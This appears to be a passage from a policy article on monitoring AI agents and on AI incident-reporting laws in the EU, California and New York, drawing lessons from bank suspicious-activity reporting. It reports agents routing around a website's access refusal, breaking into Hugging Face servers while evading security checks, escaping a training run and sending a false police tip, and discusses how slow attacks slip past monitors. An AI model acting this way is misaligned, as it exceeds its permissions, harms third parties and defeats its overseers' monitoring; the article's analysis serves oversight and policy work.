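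### Deciding what an agent is allowed to do

Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitor "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". If a company has not specified what an agent may do, reviewers have to guess whether an action is a violation, and they may guess differently. Some false alarms could therefore come from unclear permissions. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce these false alarms but leave the permissions unclear.

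Arora gave the example of an OpenAI agent that had to summarize public data on medical spending. When the Australian Medicare website denied it access by one route, it tried another. He argued that the system should have treated this as a red flag. That seems right when a website has refused access, but agents often have to try a second approach because a file is missing or a command fails. If the monitor flagged every change of approach, most of its alarms would probably be benign triggers. A narrower rule could flag an agent only when it was refused permission and then tried a route that avoided the refusal.

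He also warned that monitors are likely to miss slow attempts in which no single step looks dramatic. Lowering the threshold for every step would catch more of these, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary work. Adding up weak signals over an agent's whole history, as risk-based alerting does for computers and users, may work better. OpenAI's investigating agent can read that history, but only after the reviewer flags something in the recent part.

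### What a comparison between companies would need

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also acknowledged cases in which their agents tried to gain more access than they were allowed. The number of acknowledged cases is a poor guide to which company monitors best, since a company that looks harder will find more.

Alert rates would be comparable only if the companies defined an event the same way. If one turn in a 50-turn session raises an alarm, the rate is 2% when each turn counts as an event and 100% when each session does. The companies would also have to say whether their counts include alarms that an AI investigator closed before any person saw them.

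The most useful figure on false alarms would be the share of pages that people judged to be true after investigation, with benign triggers and deliberate tests listed separately. A company could publish this without revealing how its monitors work. It should report training, tests and everyday use separately, because the base rate may differ a hundredfold among them.

A figure for missed incidents would have to come from random review or planted cases, and it would need to be reported with the number of sessions people checked. Finding no serious incidents in 50,000 random sessions is much stronger evidence than finding none in 500. With 500, up to about 0.6% of all sessions could still contain one.

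## Rules for reporting AI incidents to governments

Once a company decides that an alarm about its AI was real, the law may require it to tell a government. Like detection systems, reporting laws have a threshold, which legislators set mainly through their definition of an incident. The deadline and the penalty also affect how many reports arrive and how many of them matter.

### Three laws and a voluntary code

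Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models) to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies can show that they comply through a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The code sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

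The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the computing power used in training. New York's RAISE Act shares some of SB 53's key definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
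|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, plus a serious cybersecurity breach | Any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" (listed below) | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
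| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for 24-hour notices, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
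| Status in December 2026 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | In use, voluntary | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident are:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
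- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can be fined for failing to do so.

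California may soon change these rules. In November 2026, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that companies report more kinds of incidents and do so within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These are proposals for the legislature, which returns on December 7.

### Would the Hugging Face breach count?

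The July 2026 breach is a useful test of these definitions because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without physically hurting anyone. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The first three parts of California's definition don't fit because, although OpenAI lost control of its agents, nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. Only the fourth part covers near misses, since it requires no harm. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, which might count as deception. The exception for tests might not apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not evasion of OpenAI's own monitoring. But OpenAI would also have had to conclude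 that the evasion showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI afterward asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). New York's law probably wouldn't have covered the breach either, had it been in force, because it defines catastrophic risk the same way.

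The model that carried out most of the breach was for internal research only. California counts a model as a frontier model whether or not the company has released it. Incident reports there must include whether the incident involved internal use, and large developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York will also require incident reports to include whether internal use was involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

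In the EU, the duty to report begins only when a company puts a model on the market, so The Next Web doubted that it applied to the internal model involved in the breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, and if OpenAI had already put it on the EU market, the Act could have covered the breach for that reason, even if the internal model's involvement was not enough.

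Whether an incident must be reported also depends on the kind of harm. A break-in at a software company fits the code's "serious cybersecurity breach" well, but it is not obviously serious harm to property. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticizes the code for leaving the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. A break-in by a model that no company has sold would be the hardest case for the EU rules, though the danger to the victim would be the same.

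### What happened with bank reports

Experience with money laundering suggests that broadening the definition of a reportable incident, the obvious remedy, can go too far. US banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a customer is moving the proceeds of crime. A bank that fails to report can be fined heavily, while one that reports an innocent customer usually pays only for the paperwork.

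The economist Előd Takáts modeled the consequences in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank monitors transactions and learns something about each one that the government doesn't know. The bank decides which to report, and the government uses the reports to choose what to investigate. If the government uncovers money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The government cannot check how suspicious a transaction looked to the bank at the time, so the bank can't rely on the defense that the evidence seemed weak.

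A small fine gives the bank too little reason to look for crime. As the fine rises, the bank reports more real cases, but past a certain point it also reports transactions it considers only slightly suspicious. In the extreme case, it reports every transaction, and the government can't tell from the reports which ones to investigate. Takáts calls this crying wolf, but it differs from the cry-wolf effect described earlier. The reports lose their value even if officials keep reading them with full attention, because the bank no longer separates strong suspicions from weak ones.

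Fines for failing to report crimes can push a bank to report transactions that are very unlikely to be criminal. Suppose a report costs $500 to prepare, and an unreported crime has a 10% chance of being discovered and bringing a $1 million fine. The expected fine for not reporting a criminal transaction is then $100,000, so the bank saves money on average by reporting any transaction it thinks has more than a 0.5% chance of being criminal. A $10 million fine lowers that threshold to 0.05%.

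Takáts proposed smaller fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which would give them a reason to hold back their weakest suspicions. He found the US record consistent with his model, since fines and reports had increased over about a decade while money laundering prosecutions had fallen. This is suggestive, but prosecutors may also have changed their priorities, particularly after the September 11 attacks.

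The number of reports has kept growing. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects them, received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, or roughly 12,600 a day. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, law enforcement followed up with the bank on a median of 4% of reports. Banks have an interest in a low figure because they pay for the reporting and would like less of it, and the figure leaves out any reports that investigators used without contacting the bank.

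Official reviews are more favorable. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated from a survey of six federal law enforcement agencies that 72% of their personnel had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. These included other reports that banks must file, such as those on large cash transactions. The figure counts investigators rather than reports, so most reports could still have gone unused.

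The main argument for collecting so many reports is that one with no use today may help a later investigation, even if nobody reads it when it arrives. An agent who already has a suspect can search millions of reports for a name in seconds, and a report of a weak suspicion from three years ago may then lead the agent to an accomplice or a hidden account.

AI incident reports could serve as a similar archive. If a company found that its agents had escaped through a flaw in a widely used program, officials could search for earlier reports of the same flaw elsewhere. But they would have to know what to look for, so an archive wouldn't have helped anyone foresee in early July that OpenAI's agents were about to attack another company. To foresee an attack like that, an official has to read the right report soon after it arrives.

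### When an office can read 200 reports

Suppose a government office can read 200 AI incident reports a year. Under a narrow rule, companies send 150 reports, ten of them about serious problems, and the office reads them all. Under a broad rule, companies send 2,000 reports, 14 of them about serious problems. If officials pick 200 of these at random, they will read an average of 1.4 serious ones. The office therefore receives four more serious reports under the broad rule but reads about nine fewer.

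Officials reading at random would have to go through about 1,430 of the 2,000 reports to find ten serious cases, which would take seven times the staff. Ranking the reports first would take less staff time. If the office can sort them so that at least 11 of the 14 serious ones are in the first 200, the broad rule works better than the narrow one. So the office should know how well it can rank reports before the legislature broadens the definition. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the triage of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

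A broad rule may also change what the 14 reports contain. A company that has to file every week may assign the reports to junior staff with a template, so that the report of a serious incident looks much like that of a trivial one. The office would then find it harder to rank reports just as it came to depend on ranking them.

### Incidents that companies keep to themselves

California is currently more likely to receive too few incident reports under SB 53 than too many. Few companies develop frontier models, whereas thousands of banks file suspicious activity reports. The law also defines incidents narrowly, and its maximum fine is small for a company with billions in revenue.

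California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how much may go unreported. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint, filed on November 16, 2026, alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but admitted more than 80 to investigators. If that is true, the public knew of about a third at most. No court has tested these claims, and the 80 were not all successful attacks. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. California sued under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws, not for failing to report under SB 53.

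The complaint also adds to OpenAI's account of the September escape. It says the training run continued for two hours after the alert before reviewers intervened. A government that relies on a company's own description may miss details like this.

A company also has to judge whether an incident meets the definition, and it has reasons to decide that the incident does not. Suppose reporting would cost it $5 million in lawsuits and bad publicity. A $1 million fine for staying silent would not make reporting worthwhile, even if the state were certain to find out, unless being caught hiding the incident did further damage. The EU's penalty is a much stronger deterrent. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, though regulators seldom impose the maximum.

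Penalties on that scale could in time produce the defensive reporting that Takáts described. The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times those in the final law, according to Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*. In the bank example, a bank facing a tenth of the fine would file only when the chance of a crime was ten times as high.

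Reports may also come late. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a newsletter skeptical of the alarm over such incidents, reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government after an agent got into non-public files on a Medicare statistics website. It also describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip in July to a website about unsolved murders. The company discovered this on September 28 and told the Philadelphia police nine days later, on October 7. That was well within California's 15-day limit for incidents that qualify, but more than two months after the event. Better monitoring could have brought the report forward by two months, compared with a week at most for a 48-hour deadline.

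When the deadline starts therefore matters as much as its length. Engadget describes New York's 72 hours as running from the incident, but Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, on the version signed in December 2025, says they run from when the company determines that an incident occurred. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach until a week after it ended, so on Engadget's reading the deadline would have passed before the company knew there was anything to report. Starting the deadline at the company's determination avoids that problem but gives companies a reason to investigate slowly. The EU code partly closes this loophole by including cases where a company reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains for critical infrastructure.

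### Getting better reports

Grading incidents by severity is the most direct way to help an office that can't read every report. The EU code does this through its reporting deadlines, which are shortest for attacks on infrastructure. But it grades mostly by harm that has occurred, so a near miss ranks at the bottom or is left out, however bad it could have been. An agent that reached a hospital's controls and then stopped would matter more than one that deleted a few files. A better scale would also count harm that was reasonably possible. Companies would still choose the grade and might choose a low one to avoid attention, so officials would need to read a random sample of the low-graded reports.

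A short first notice with details to follow addresses both lateness and overload. If an official can skim a notice in a twentieth of the time it takes to read a full report, the office in the example could skim all 2,000 notices in half its time and read 100 full reports in the other half. If officials caught 80% of the serious cases by skimming and selected no more than 100 notices for full review, they would find about 11 of the 14 serious cases, slightly more than under the narrow rule.

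California requires only an initial report, which gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. Companies that follow the EU code send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The quality of the final report depends on the evidence the company has kept. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the laws in California, New York and Illinois don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a company must keep.

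Protecting companies that report in good faith would give them less reason to stay silent. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether that will hold in practice. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but the state's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own public disclosures, which may lead other companies to disclose less. A law could bar the state from using a report as evidence but still let it prove the same facts in other ways. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could then escape responsibility for reckless testing by filing a report.

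Protecting good-faith reports also lowers the legal risk of filing a weak one. US law shields banks from civil liability for their suspicious activity reports, which may be one reason they file so many. Such protection therefore suits a system with too few reports. Takáts's fee is meant to reduce excess reporting, so charging it for AI incident reports would be a mistake now, though it might make sense if companies began filing thousands.

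Employees can report what a company has decided to keep quiet. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they disclose a serious danger to the authorities. Newsom's panel wants to extend this protection to contractors and former employees. Outside organizations that test models have no such protection, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Anyone can submit a report through Cal OES's website, so Hugging Face could itself have reported the attack. But Cal OES must review reports from developers, while it can choose whether to review those from the public.

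Feedback could improve the reports without a change in the law. If officials told companies which reports had been useful and why, the companies could learn where the threshold for reporting should be. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that most banks did not regularly receive feedback on their reports. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI office could comment on every report at first.

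Neither the EU nor California appears to have published a count of the AI incident reports it has received, and New York's system has not started. Cal OES must publish its first annual summary on January 1, 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* showed none filed as of August 2026. The summary will give anonymized, combined information about the incidents the office has reviewed. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because a year of dangerous near misses could produce no reports under SB 53's definition of an incident.
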